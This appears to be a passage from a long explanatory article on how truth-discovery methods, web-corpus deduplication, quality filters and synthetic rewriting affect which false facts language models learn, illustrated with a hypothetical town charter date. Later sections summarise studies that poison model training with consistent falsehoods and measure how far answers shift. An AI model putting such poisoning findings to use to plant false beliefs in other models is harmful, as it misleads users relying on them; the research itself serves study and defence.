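Ordinary web pages don't list authors or departure times in columns. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to these pages using 16 programs that read pages and extract facts as *triples*, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). The programs extracted 2.8 billion triples from more than two billion pages. The team could score the 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites that had at least five triples the programs had probably extracted correctly.

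The extraction programs made far more mistakes than the pages did, so a naive score would have counted the programs' errors against the websites. In one example, four pages give Obama's nationality as the USA, two give Kenya and two don't mention it. Five extraction programs produce twelve readings of "USA" and twelve of "Kenya" from these pages. The team's model estimates the reliability of each program and each page separately. After it discards the probable misreadings, four pages support the USA and two support Kenya. If each page has a reliability of 0.6 and there are ten possible wrong values, as in the example of the Harnwick travel sites, the probability that the USA is correct is 99.5%.

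The team checked its predictions against Freebase, a public database of facts, and against simple rules, such as a limit of 1,000 pounds on an athlete's weight. Separating page errors from extraction errors cut the average squared error of the predicted probabilities from 0.131 to 0.105. Starting each site with a reliability based on Freebase, instead of the same default for all, cut it to 0.054. Part of that second gain is to be expected because Freebase also supplied many of the test answers.

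The researchers then compared their scores with PageRank, Google's measure of a page's standing, based on how many pages link to it and how well linked those pages are. Across 2,000 randomly chosen websites, the two scores were almost uncorrelated. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust.

The team also checked ten facts by hand from each of 100 random sites with trust scores above 0.9. It judged 85 of the sites trustworthy, and only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5. Most of the 15 that failed did so because their facts were trivial. For example, a site about Hindi films repeatedly stated that a film was in Hindi. The team did not check a random sample of low-scoring sites in the same way, so the results support the high scores better than the low ones.

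The Google test did not discount copies. Comparing every pair of its 5.6 million sites would take about 16 trillion comparisons per round. *Scaling up Copy Detection* describes a shortcut that looks first at the values most likely to be false, compares only sites that share one, and stops once the evidence is clear. This made detection 100 to 1,000 times faster and handled thousands of sources in seconds, but the Google team judged that scaling to billions of pages needed more work. Without the discount, a hundred content-farm pages with the same false claim count as a hundred independent sources, and each makes the others look more reliable. Starting from Freebase limits the damage on facts that Freebase contains, but these are seldom the obscure facts that copied errors concern.

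### What became of it

In early 2015 some news sites reported that Google would start ranking search results by accuracy. A company spokesperson told Computerworld that the work was research and that Google had no specific plans to use it in its products. Communications of the ACM's *True or False?* includes the same statement. John Mueller of Google said in March 2015 that the company was not using it to rank pages, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2015). Google could have started using it later, but there is no public evidence that it did.

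Source weighting has since returned in retrieval systems for language models. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) starts with a weight for each type of source, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.75 for established news and 0.30 for AI-generated text, and adjusts the weights after each query. In a ten-query test with simulated feedback, the weight for peer-reviewed work rose to 1.00. In the 2009 formula, a source with a reliability of 1 gets infinite weight, and Dong and colleagues warn against such extreme values. Giving a whole type one weight also hides differences in reliability within it, since the *Cureus* article that presented bixonimania as real was peer-reviewed.

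*A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) is closer to the earlier work because it scores each source separately. After each answer, the system rates the documents it used and updates the reliability scores of the sources that supplied them. Its published procedure does not check for copying between sources.

### A reliable source that errs once

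The method is weakest when a reliable source makes a mistake. The Harnwick resident's local-history site has a reliability of 0.95 and wrongly gives 1724. With ten possible wrong years, its weight is 5.25, which exceeds the archivist's 3.69 even without copies. If the historian's page also has a reliability of 0.8, the two independent reports have a combined weight of 7.38, which is enough to correct the error if the copies count for little. Four copies with a reliability of 0.6 would add 10.83 to the resident's side if counted in full.

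The program is unlikely to discount the copies. A site that copies from a good source shares mostly true claims with it, which is weak evidence of copying. The shared mistake would be strong evidence only if the program already considered 1724 false, but the resident's high reliability makes it look true. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, note that copy detection of this kind "becomes ineffective" when the copied source is a good one. The hotel's page provides even less evidence of copying, since it shares only one claim with the resident's.

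Dong and colleagues measured a deliberate version of this problem in a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, five of them independent. They added a group of sources that agreed on a false value and were otherwise accurate. Four such sources were enough to make the program accept one false value. The group needed more than 700 sources to make it accept five, because more shared errors revealed the copying.

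### Sources reliable in one field

Giving each source a single score treats it as equally reliable on every subject. Suppose an encyclopedia makes 900 claims about chemistry, of which 855 are true, and 100 about local history, of which 30 are true. Its overall reliability is 0.885, so its weight is 4.34, and it outvotes the archivist on the date of Harnwick's charter. If it were scored on local history alone, its reliability would be 0.3 and its weight 1.46, and the archivist would outvote it.

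*Truth Finding on the Deep Web* tested the obvious remedy, a separate score for each kind of claim, such as closing price or departure gate, with mixed results. Separate scores raised accuracy on one day's stock data from 91.1% to 93.0%. On flight data, they lowered accuracy for one day from 84.4% to 83.3% but raised the average over a month from 86.6% to 95.6%.

Finer scores also need more data. In Google's test, 74% of the web addresses supplied fewer than five triples, too few to judge a single page, let alone a page on one subject. The team's program therefore merged small sources, first with others that gave the same kind of fact on the same website, and then into the whole site. Even a score for a site's founding dates would combine dates for well-documented capitals with dates for small towns, where errors are much harder to check.

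### Coordinated sources that do not copy

Sources can also agree on a falsehood without copying each other. Most flight sites give the departure time as when the plane leaves the gate, but some give the take-off time. Two sites that use take-off will repeatedly report the same "wrong" times, so the program mislabels them as copiers and gives their votes less weight. The lower weight is still reasonable, because their agreement comes from a shared rule and not from two separate checks.

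Deliberate coordination is harder to detect. The method compares claims rather than wording, so rewriting or translating an article does not hide the copying. If the Pravda network's sites share many claims that the program rates as false, it will link them. But a group that coordinates on only a few claims can go undetected. In the same simulation, a group that took 80% of its other claims from a common source needed about 500 members to make the program accept one false value. When members took only half of their other claims from that source, they looked independent and six were enough. From the claims alone, the program cannot distinguish six sources that agreed on a lie from six that each found the same fact.

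Information other than the claims themselves can help identify sources that depend on one another. According to the survey by Li, Gao and colleagues, one system for judging reports on Twitter used records of who followed and reposted whom to find dependent accounts. For websites, the equivalent would be evidence of common ownership, such as Viginum's finding that one company ran the Pravda sites.

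The discount can also fall on sources that did not copy. The basic formula treats every wrong value as equally likely, but some mistakes are easier to make than others. Two people could independently mistype 1742 as 1724, but they are unlikely to both write 1609. Dong and colleagues offer a version of the formula that treats agreement on common mistakes as weaker evidence of copying.

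## What the cleaning of a web corpus does to a repeated error

Dong and colleagues' method finds copies by comparing claims, while the programs that clean a pretraining corpus find them by comparing wording. Whether a copy of an error survives the cleaning therefore depends mainly on how much the person who copied it changed the text.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, built FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, each the result of one crawl. FineWeb is a good example because *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents every step and the experiments behind them.

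### Eleven pages about one charter

Suppose a travel magazine takes the wrong Harnwick date, 1724, from the hotel's website and publishes it in a 500-word article. Three sites reprint the article word for word. One newspaper changes ten scattered words, another changes twenty, and a third prints only the first 300 words. A German site translates the article, and two bloggers retell it in their own words. The eleventh page is the archivist's list of the town's documents, which includes the charter of 1742. Common Crawl captures all eleven pages in the same snapshot.

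FineWeb's programs first discard pages from a list of adult sites, which removes none of these pages. They then extract the main text without most menus and other clutter, so reprints on differently designed sites look alike. A language classifier keeps only pages with an English score of at least 0.65, which removes the German translation.

The next filters check the form of the text. Some drop pages that are very short or repetitive. Penedo and colleagues added three of their own, which drop a page if at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters, or if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines. The magazine article and its English copies are ordinary prose and pass. The archivist's list consists of short lines such as "Market charter, 1742", which the filters can't distinguish from a list of keywords, so they remove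 the only page with the right date. The three filters together removed about 22% of the tokens and raised average benchmark scores by about 1%.

### How MinHash finds near-copies

Nine English pages remain, and all of them give 1724. To find the copies among them, FineWeb's deduplication program divides each page into *shingles*, overlapping runs of five consecutive words. The 500-word article has 496 shingles. The *Jaccard similarity* of two pages is the number of shingles they share, divided by the number of different shingles in the two pages together. Each changed word alters the five shingles that contain it, so ten scattered changes alter 50. The first newspaper's version shares 446 shingles with the original, and the two together have 546 different shingles, so their similarity is 0.82.

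Comparing every pair of pages in a crawl of 2.2 billion would take more than two billion billion comparisons. *MinHash* avoids this with hash functions, which turn a piece of text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The program applies one hash function to every shingle on a page and keeps only the smallest number. Each distinct shingle across two pages is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the pages' numbers match only if that shingle is on both. The chance of a match is therefore the pages' Jaccard similarity, *s*.

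FineWeb uses 112 hash functions, so 112 numbers stand for each page. *Locality-sensitive hashing* then finds likely copies without comparing every pair. The program splits the 112 numbers into *b* = 14 buckets of *r* = 8 and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one bucket, which it can discover by sorting. The numbers in one bucket all agree with probability *s*^*r*, and every bucket fails with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*, so

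chance of a match = 1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b* = 1 − (1 − *s*^8)^14.

The chance that two pages are matched as near-duplicates is then 56% at a similarity of 0.70, 77% at 0.75, 92% at 0.80 and 98.8% at 0.85. RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus, used 450 buckets of 20 hashes, which makes the cut-off sharper (30% at 0.70 and 99.5% at 0.80) but requires 9,000 hash functions.

An experiment with paraphrases gives a rough similarity for the bloggers' versions. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, had three language models paraphrase 100-token passages. The closest paraphrases, from GPT-4o, kept on average 29 of the original's 97 four-token sequences, a similarity of about 0.18. FineWeb's shingles are longer, so the similarity under its method would be lower.

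| Page | Similarity to the article | Chance of a match | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three word-for-word reprints | 1.00 | 100% | Merged with the original |
| Reprint with 10 words changed | 0.82 | 95% | Merged with the original |
| Reprint with 20 words changed | 0.66 | 42% | Stays |
| Reprint of the first 300 words | 0.60 | 20% | Stays |
| Two retellings | 0.18 or less | At most 1 in 65,000 | Both stay |

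The program keeps one page, chosen at random, from each group of duplicates. The most likely outcome is that five pages survive, all giving 1724. The shortened reprint probably stays, although every sentence in it is pasted, because the missing 200 words lower its similarity. Deduplication almost never removes a rewritten copy. Of the content farm's 120 Harnwick pages, the language filter would remove the 100 translations, but deduplication would leave the 20 English rewrites.

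The random choice can also remove a correction. If one of the three exact reprints later changed 1724 to 1742, its similarity to the others would still be 0.98. The program would put it in the same group of five and keep the corrected version only one time in five.

### Why the same page stays in many times

FineWeb removes duplicates within each snapshot but not between snapshots. Penedo and colleagues first tried deduplicating all 96 snapshots together, starting with the newest and working backwards. This removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on a sample of the remaining text did little better than models trained on text that had not been deduplicated.

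Penedo and colleagues tested the effect of removing pages that recur across web snapshots. Using a snapshot from 2013, they trained one model on the 10% of text that survived this process and another on text that had been removed. The model trained on the removed text did better. The surviving text contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. A well-kept page tends to stay online for years and recur in later snapshots, so removing everything that recurs leaves the pages that soon disappeared. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave better models. Penedo and colleagues suspect that the main benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups of hundreds of thousands of duplicate pages, and that thinning out groups of fewer than about 100 does harm.

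Most of the corpus consisted of repeated captures of the same web addresses, since keeping only one page per address removed 71.5% of the tokens. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent also found many copies in FineWeb-Edu, a selection of the most educational pages in FineWeb, as reported in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*. When they applied MinHash across all snapshots of a version with 6.28 trillion tokens, only 16% of the tokens remained.

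An error on a page that the crawler often visits therefore counts many times. If the encyclopedia article on Harnwick is in 60 snapshots and the resident's page is in two, the corpus can hold 60 captures of the article and two of the page. If an editor corrects the article halfway through that period, 30 captures still give 1724. Deduplicating each snapshot separately gave better benchmark scores, but it keeps these outdated captures. Deduplicating all the snapshots together, newest first, would have removed them and kept the corrected version.

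### How many copies to keep

Later corpus developers disagree about how to handle repeated text. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a model with 70 billion parameters, for which the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence removed duplicates across the whole corpus. A search for exact copies reduced 48.8 billion entries to 40.2 billion, and MinHash was then used to keep one page from each remaining group of near-duplicates. Priority went to curated sources over Common Crawl and to newer pages over older ones, so the process would usually keep a corrected page.

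The developers then reintroduced repetition in a controlled form when they assembled the training mix. A Common Crawl page with 2 to 5 duplicates received a weight of 3, one with up to 100 a weight of 5, one with 101 to 1,000 a weight of 8, and one with more than 1,000 a weight of 10. The developers regard the number of years a page stays online as a simple and effective sign of quality. But their duplicate count does not distinguish a page that the crawler captured in 40 snapshots from a paragraph that 40 sites copied.

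Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *xGen-small Technical Report*, describe a different choice for two small Salesforce models. They object to pipelines that keep duplicates without saying so, because repetition then influences the model unseen. They record how often each page appears and use that frequency as one of several signs of quality when they select training text. They also keep several pages from each group of near-copies, so that a page they choose to repeat appears in different wordings. For each page, they record the number of snapshots that contain it, to measure how long it has lasted, and the number of domains that carry it. One operator can inflate the domain count, as the Pravda network does with its 97 sites.

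Wang and colleagues count repeated passages instead of repeated pages. They split each page at line breaks and sentence endings, merge pieces shorter than 32 characters, and count how often each passage occurs in the corpus. If a passage of *L* characters occurs *C* times, they initially keep

*T* = 1 + (*g* − 1) × (1 − *L*/512), rounded up, where *g* = *C* × 0.97^(*C* − 1).

The program keeps one copy of a passage of 512 characters or more. For a sentence of 128 characters, its formula keeps 4 copies out of 5, 10 out of 33, 3 out of 120 and 1 out of 1,000. The reasoning is that a passage found a few times may be a quotation, while one found thousands of times is usually a menu or a copyright notice. To keep pages readable, the program deletes only stretches of at least 100 characters, so a short sentence in the middle of original text stays.

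This method would find the pasted sentences in the shortened Harnwick reprint, which MinHash probably misses. However, the program replaces every number with a placeholder before it compares passages, so that it can match templates that differ only in their figures. It therefore treats "Harnwick received its charter in 1724" and "Harnwick received its charter in 1742" as the same passage, and the order of the pages in the corpus determines which one survives.

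### Is frequency a sign of worth?

The best evidence for keeping repetition comes from FineWeb's 2013 snapshot, where the recurring pages produced a better model than the rest. Nijkamp and colleagues report that frequent documents were also better on average in their own tests, but acknowledge that there is little formal evidence in the literature. Wang and colleagues started from a corpus without duplicate pages and compared keeping one copy of every repeated passage with keeping the number that the formula allows. On Natural Questions, a test of factual questions that people typed into Google, the one-copy model scored 24.3 and the other 28.1. A model trained on the corpus before either step scored 27.7. Removing every repetition seems to have made the model worse at recalling facts, as the earlier studies of rare facts would suggest.

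One reason to remove repeated text is efficiency, because a model learns little from another copy of the same cookie notice. Another is quality, because the most frequent text is seldom the best. In the corpus for *K2-V2*, groups of 1,000 or more near-identical pages were usually disclaimers and terms and conditions. Groups of more than 1,000 still received the highest weight, although they made up less than 0.01% of the training mix.

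The experiments on both sides give limited evidence about errors because they measure whether repeated pages make a better model on general benchmarks. FineWeb's also used models with only 1.7 billion parameters. A page that many sites have carried for ten years is probably well written and right about most things, but giving it more weight also gives more weight to the sentence with the mistyped date. Frequency can therefore help in choosing which pages to learn from, even if it is a poor guide to which of two dates is correct.

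### What near-copies add to a model's memory

Deduplication matters more because models learn from altered copies of a passage as well as exact ones. Shilov and colleagues tested this by inserting artificial 100-token passages, along with altered versions of each, into the training data of four small models. They measured how reliably a test could use a model's probabilities to identify which passages the model had trained on. They also repeated the experiment with exact copies, so they could express the effect of an altered copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact one.

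The most similar versions counted for up to about 0.8 of an exact repetition. A copy with 10% of its tokens replaced at random counted for 0.60 to 0.65, depending on the model, so two such copies added more than one exact repetition. With half the tokens replaced, the fraction was still 0.13 to 0.19. The models memorized wording more than meaning. Paraphrases counted for 0.13 to 0.34, with higher figures for those that shared more word sequences with the original. Choosing replacement words that fitted the sentence raised the fraction only from 0.54 to 0.65 when 10% of the tokens were replaced.

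Near-copies are also common in corpora that developers have deduplicated. SlimPajama has 627 billion tokens after deduplication removed half its text. Shilov and colleagues chose 100 passages that each still occurred about 1,000 times in it, and found roughly 4,000 further versions of each that differed by no more than about 14%. They chose these passages because the passages were repeated, so this ratio of near-copies to exact copies does not apply to ordinary text. One example was a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes that followed the same template.

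By these figures, the Harnwick reprint with 20 changed words, which has a good chance of surviving FineWeb, would reinforce the magazine's sentence at more than 0.6 of the rate of an exact copy. The bloggers' versions would add much less to the model's memory of the wording, but they may add more to its knowledge of the date. The experiment tested whether a model recognised a passage, not whether it could answer a question, and *Facts in Stats* found that varied wording helps a model recall a fact. Paraphrases may therefore be the copies that best teach a model an error, as well as the hardest to remove.

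### What quality filters and source weights reward

Most recent pipelines add a classifier that scores each page. To make FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The scoring criteria included relevance to school subjects, coherence, clear organisation and suitability for young pupils, but not accuracy. The team then trained a much smaller model to predict these ratings, ran it on all of FineWeb, and kept the pages that scored at least 3.

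The selection worked well by the usual measure, test scores. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, compared with 33% for one trained on FineWeb. On a test of school science, the scores were 57% and 46%. Educational pages may well be more accurate than average about the subjects in those tests. But the classifier would probably favour the Harnwick teacher's worksheet, which explains the town's history clearly and includes exercises, even though it gives 1724, as the hotel's page does, and is further from the charter. The classifier would be likely to reject the hotel's page, since FineWeb-Edu contains less text on places and travel than FineWeb does.

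*Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2025) compared four quality classifiers by training a model on the pages each one selected. Average benchmark scores ranged from 49.5% to 53.8%, and the highest came from a classifier built to favour text that helps with benchmarks. A developer who chooses a filter by benchmark score will notice if it discards basic science, but no common benchmark tests when Harnwick received its charter. The filter in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* is an exception among published filters because it scores factual accuracy, although the model that assigns the score can't consult a record either.

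Source weights have a similar effect. *K2-V2* used a classifier and a formatting score, which counts features such as headings, lists and tables, to select the best 22% of its web pages. Those pages supplied 27% of the final training mix, and all the other web pages together supplied 30%. Another part of the mix consists of Wikipedia articles with the opening summary of every linked article added at the end. If the summary for Harnwick gives the wrong date, 1724, and 30 articles link to it, this step creates 30 more documents with that date without anyone outside the project copying it.

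### New copies made by developers

Developers also create copies by having a language model rewrite web pages, usually to get more training text out of the pages they consider good. Nvidia's recipe, introduced in *Nemotron-CC* (2024), uses five instructions for rewriting a page. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that the company first rewrote only high-quality pages, then applied the five instructions to the next-best pages from 110 Common Crawl snapshots. This produced 2.1 trillion new tokens.

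Nvidia also translated pages from nine languages, including German, into English, kept those that its classifiers rated well, and rewrote the best of them with four of the instructions. FineWeb's language filter removes the German translation of the Harnwick article, but Nvidia's process could turn it into an English document and up to four paraphrases. Each would count as new text because it would share few word sequences with any page on the web.

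A faithful rewrite repeats the errors in its source. *RePro* (2025) describes a rewriting model trained with rewards for better prose and for preserving the meaning, structure and length of the original text.

The questions and answers in *K2-V2* have the same weakness. A language model wrote them from the selected web pages, and the developers added them to the end of each page. Another model then checked a sample of 8,000 documents, giving a point for each pair that the page fully supported, and the average score was above 95%. If a page wrongly dated Harnwick's charter to 1724, a pair giving that date would pass, while a pair giving the correct date, 1742, would not earn the point.

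Rewriting can also hide signs that a page is unreliable. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a small German-language model whose developers used another language model to rewrite pages they had judged educationally poor, about 84 billion tokens in all. Each page was rewritten as an expert textbook, a children's textbook or a blog. A model trained only on the rewritten text did about as well as models trained on pages that were good to begin with. A wrong date on a badly written page could reappear in the style of a textbook, without the spelling mistakes and advertising that might have made a reader doubt it.

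*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared combinations of instructions, rewriting models and source pages, and used the best one to create a corpus of 486 billion tokens. It judged each combination by the trained model's benchmark scores. These scores can show that rewriting helps with reading comprehension or common knowledge, but not what happened to an individual claim.

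*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) broke rewritten medical notes into single facts and compared them with the originals. With one model, 97% of the facts in the rewritten notes were correct and 81% of the original facts survived. With another, the figures were 90% and 59%. The models misread the clinical context, confused blood pressure with breathing rate, and sometimes made up names and dates. Clinical notes are full of shorthand, so errors are probably rarer in rewritten web pages. But across trillions of tokens, even a low error rate would add many false statements that couldn't be corrected at the source, because no web page contains them.

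## Models trained on contradictory answers

Even after cleaning, a corpus can contain several versions of the same fact. The version a model learns depends on how many pages give each one and on whether the wrong pages repeat the same error.

### Ten right pages and ten wrong ones

Suppose that twenty pages in a corpus give a year for Harnwick's charter, and ten of them give the correct one, 1742. If the other ten contain independent errors, they will probably give ten different years. In that case, 1742 would have 50% of the mentions and each false year would have 5%. If the ten wrong pages all got their date from the resident's typing error, 1724, then 1742 and 1724 would each have 50%.

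*Frequency matching* means giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the training text, which minimizes the training loss. Half the pages are wrong in both corpora, but a frequency-matching model that always gives its most probable answer will answer 1742 if trained on the corpus with scattered errors, and could give either year if trained on the one with copied errors. When the errors are scattered, the true year can lead with less than half the pages. With four right pages and sixteen different mistakes, for example, 1742 would still lead by 20% to 5%. If all the wrong pages repeat the same error, the true year needs a majority.

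Models also partly forget a fact between encounters, which favors answers that many pages repeat. In their 2024 experiments with invented facts, Chang and colleagues found that the gain from each encounter faded quickly at first and then more slowly. They proposed a *learnability threshold*, below which the gain disappears completely before the model encounters the fact again, so the model never learns it, however long training lasts. On this account, a false year that appears on one page has almost no lasting effect, but a model can learn a year that appears on many pages, whether it is correct or a copied error.

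In the same experiment, some passages appeared ten times word for word and others in ten paraphrases. The exact copies raised the probability of the fact more at first, but their effect faded faster, and by the end the probability was about the same for both groups. A later study, *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), found that varied restatements also make a fact easier to use. Models that had seen only one repeated sentence did worse on questions that required them to apply the fact or combine it with others.

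### A test with mathematics problems

Real models might do better than frequency matching if training favoured correct answers. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether it does by training small models from scratch. Each corpus contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Every problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one.

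In one corpus, the wrong solution contained a random slip, such as 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* = 2*x* + 11 instead of 2*x* + 15. In the other, it followed a false rule that applied to every problem of its type, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*. The random slips are like the ten separate mistakes about Harnwick, and the false rule is like the copied year.

The usual test compares the correct answer with one wrong answer and counts how often the model finds the correct one more probable. This test is misleading when errors take many forms. In the first Harnwick corpus, 1742 beats any single wrong year by 50% to 5%, even though the model has only reproduced the proportions of its training text. Krestnikov therefore listed every wrong solution that the program generating the errors could have produced, an average of 12 per problem, and calculated

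share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + the sum of *P* over all the wrong solutions).

A frequency-matching model scores exactly 50%, however many forms the errors take. The table shows the average results of four training runs for each model size.

| Parameters | Random errors: usual test | Random errors: share | One false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
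| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Models with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of the probability to correct solutions against random errors, nine points above the baseline. On the usual test, the same models scored 37 points above the baseline. Models of that size trained on a second corpus, built differently, assigned 59.4% to correct solutions.

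Small models give some probability to wrong solutions they have never seen, so the low shares for the smaller models are not evidence that they preferred errors. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no errors, the smallest still gave 36% of the probability to wrong solutions, and the largest gave 0.3%.

Models of every size scored close to 50% against the false rule, showing no preference for the truth. The scores were slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and models tend to assign shorter text a higher probability. Scores were between 46.7% and 49.3% on problems whose solutions had equal lengths.

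The difference also appeared when the models had to write out solutions. Models with 86 million parameters solved 52.8% of 500 test problems when trained with random errors and 35.5% when trained with the false rule, although both groups had seen equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

Krestnikov then changed the proportions. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct one 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% it would get if probabilities matched frequencies. Being in the majority helped a consistent error much more than it helped random ones. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and at 80% it did so in 90%. The usual test is fair here because the false rule produces only one wrong answer to each problem.

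### Two experiments withdrawn as evidence

The paper's title refers to a theory of why models learn correct answers over random errors. Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it. One correct rule describes thousands of solutions, whereas a model has to store each random error separately. If training favours whatever compresses best, then the more complicated a false system is, the more strongly a model should resist it. Krestnikov designed two experiments to show this but has withdrawn both as evidence.

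The first experiment gave each type of problem several false rules and chose one at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised the model's score on the usual test from 47% to 79%, but the correct solutions' share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The second rule had only split the false solutions' share between two answers, which made each one easier to beat, so the higher score was not strong support for the theory.

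The second experiment used a single false rule that added a number from a stored table to the result of a multiplication. A longer table made the rule more complicated. In models with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the table grew from 1 number to 64, when compared only with the wrong solution in the corpus. It fell from 55.6% to 51.3% when compared with all the wrong solutions the table could have produced. The models had not fully learned the longer tables, so they spread the probability they gave to wrong solutions over many entries.

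In these tests, a consistent error usually ties with the truth, but the cause has not been established. The simplest rule in the second experiment was an exception. It was perfectly consistent, yet the correct solution still had 55.6%. That rule spoiled only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no measured explanation for the difference.

### Errors that a model can predict

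Some errors are neither random nor the result of one rule. To study these, Krestnikov trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and varied the method of choosing the wrong answer to each problem in the corpus. The share was always calculated against the same list of about 17 possible wrong answers per problem.

When the wrong answer was chosen at random, correct solutions had between 54.5% and 56.8% of the probability. When one digit in the problem determined the wrong answer, the share of correct solutions fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. When two or three digits determined it, which is harder to learn, the share was just below 50%. A single false rule again produced a tie. Correct solutions therefore lost their advantage as the errors became easier to predict, even though there were just as many errors.

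The shares below 50% are harder to interpret than the tie. They could mean that the models had moved towards the false answers, or only that they had become less confident in the correct one. Krestnikov had deleted the models' weights, so could not check. Compared with the specific wrong answer in the corpus, the correct solution still had a share of 65.1% in the model with 474 million parameters.

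### From arithmetic to founding dates

A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but not the year of a charter. If it has learned from other problems how to expand brackets, it can use that to favour 2*x* + 15 over 2*x* + 11, which may explain the extra nine points. The advantage of correct answers over frequency matching is therefore unlikely to carry over to names and dates. The tie between a correct answer and a consistent error is more likely to carry over, because it requires only that the two answers be equally common.

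Krestnikov also ran a test on real text, 20,000 paragraphs from the English Wikipedia. A program replaced the names and numbers in half of the training text. In one version, it chose random replacements of the same kind. In the other, it replaced each name or number the same way everywhere, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. The models then compared true and altered versions of 2,000 paragraphs that they had not seen in training.

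With consistent substitutions, the models preferred the true paragraph in 45.9% to 48.7% of cases, so again they had no preference for the truth. With random substitutions, they preferred it in 69.5% to 71.5%. That isn't evidence of a preference for the truth, because a typical paragraph had eight substitutions and so many possible false versions that a model that only matched frequencies would prefer the true one in nearly every comparison.

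The stricter measure also failed on paragraphs with one name. Each paragraph had about 2,800 possible false versions, and even a model trained on unaltered text assigned the true version only 5.6% of the probability.

The Wikipedia test is closer to the web than arithmetic is, but its errors still differ from copied ones. No website replaces France with Japan throughout. A copied error is more like a wrong date for one town, and the pages around it may be right. The test also used new paragraphs, so it measured whether the models had learned a pattern of substitution, not which of two dates they remembered for a particular town.

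### Replacing facts that a model already knows

Developers sometimes update a model by continuing its pretraining on newer text, which can contradict what the model has already learned. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested this on the versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

They chose 52 well-established facts and paired each with one plausible falsehood, such as the claim that the tiger, not the cheetah, is the fastest animal. They wrote each version in the styles of encyclopedias, news reports, forums, social media and academic papers. The *poison ratio* is the share of these texts that stated the falsehood. Because each fact had only one false version, the false texts always agreed with each other.

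At a poison ratio of 10%, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. The rate was 27% to 33% at a ratio of 50% and more than 55% at 90% and 100%, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. The paper's abstract reports over 55% for ratios of 50% and above, but the detailed results reach that level only at 90%.

Typically, 25% to 35% of the answers matched neither version. Among the rest, about a tenth were false at a poison ratio of 10% and about two fifths at 50%, which is close to the proportions in the new text. The models' original training data must have included most of these facts many times, yet that seems to have protected them little. But the new text consisted entirely of statements about these facts. In a real update, the false pages would be mixed with others, some of which would repeat the truth.

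The shift also appeared in other languages. When Churina and colleagues trained the models on English text and then asked the questions in Russian, the models gave correct answers less often, although they more often gave an unclear answer than the false one.

Most changes of answer looked abrupt, with a model preferring the true answer for a long stretch of training and then switching. The changes may have been more gradual than they looked, because the researchers recorded only which of the two answers was more probable. A model's preference for the true answer can shrink steadily without changing that record until the false answer becomes more probable.

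Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on false capital cities. For the facts that the model still got right afterward, the true capital went from being about 100 million times as probable per token as the false one to only about 1.2 times as probable. Checking only the model's preferred answers to these questions would not have revealed the change.

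### How one model holds two versions

A model that has learned two versions of a fact does not seem to merge them. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, studied this with biographies of invented people. Of these people, 1,000 had two biographies each, which differed in one detail, either the university or the employer, and another 1,000 had one biography each. The researchers continued pretraining four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters (GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2, OPT and Qwen3) on these texts.

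When asked to complete a sentence about the disputed detail, the models chose the second version for between 486 and 503 of the 1,000 people. This is close to the even split that frequency matching predicts when both versions appear equally often.

To find where the conflict arises, the researchers used the *logit lens*, a technique that converts the intermediate result after each of a language model's layers into a prediction of the next word. They compared a version of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, trained on contradictory biographies with one trained without contradictions. Both became more certain of their answers at the same rate until layer 40. After that, the version trained without contradictions became almost completely certain, while the other became less certain as the competing answer gained probability. The other three models also showed the conflict only in their last few layers.

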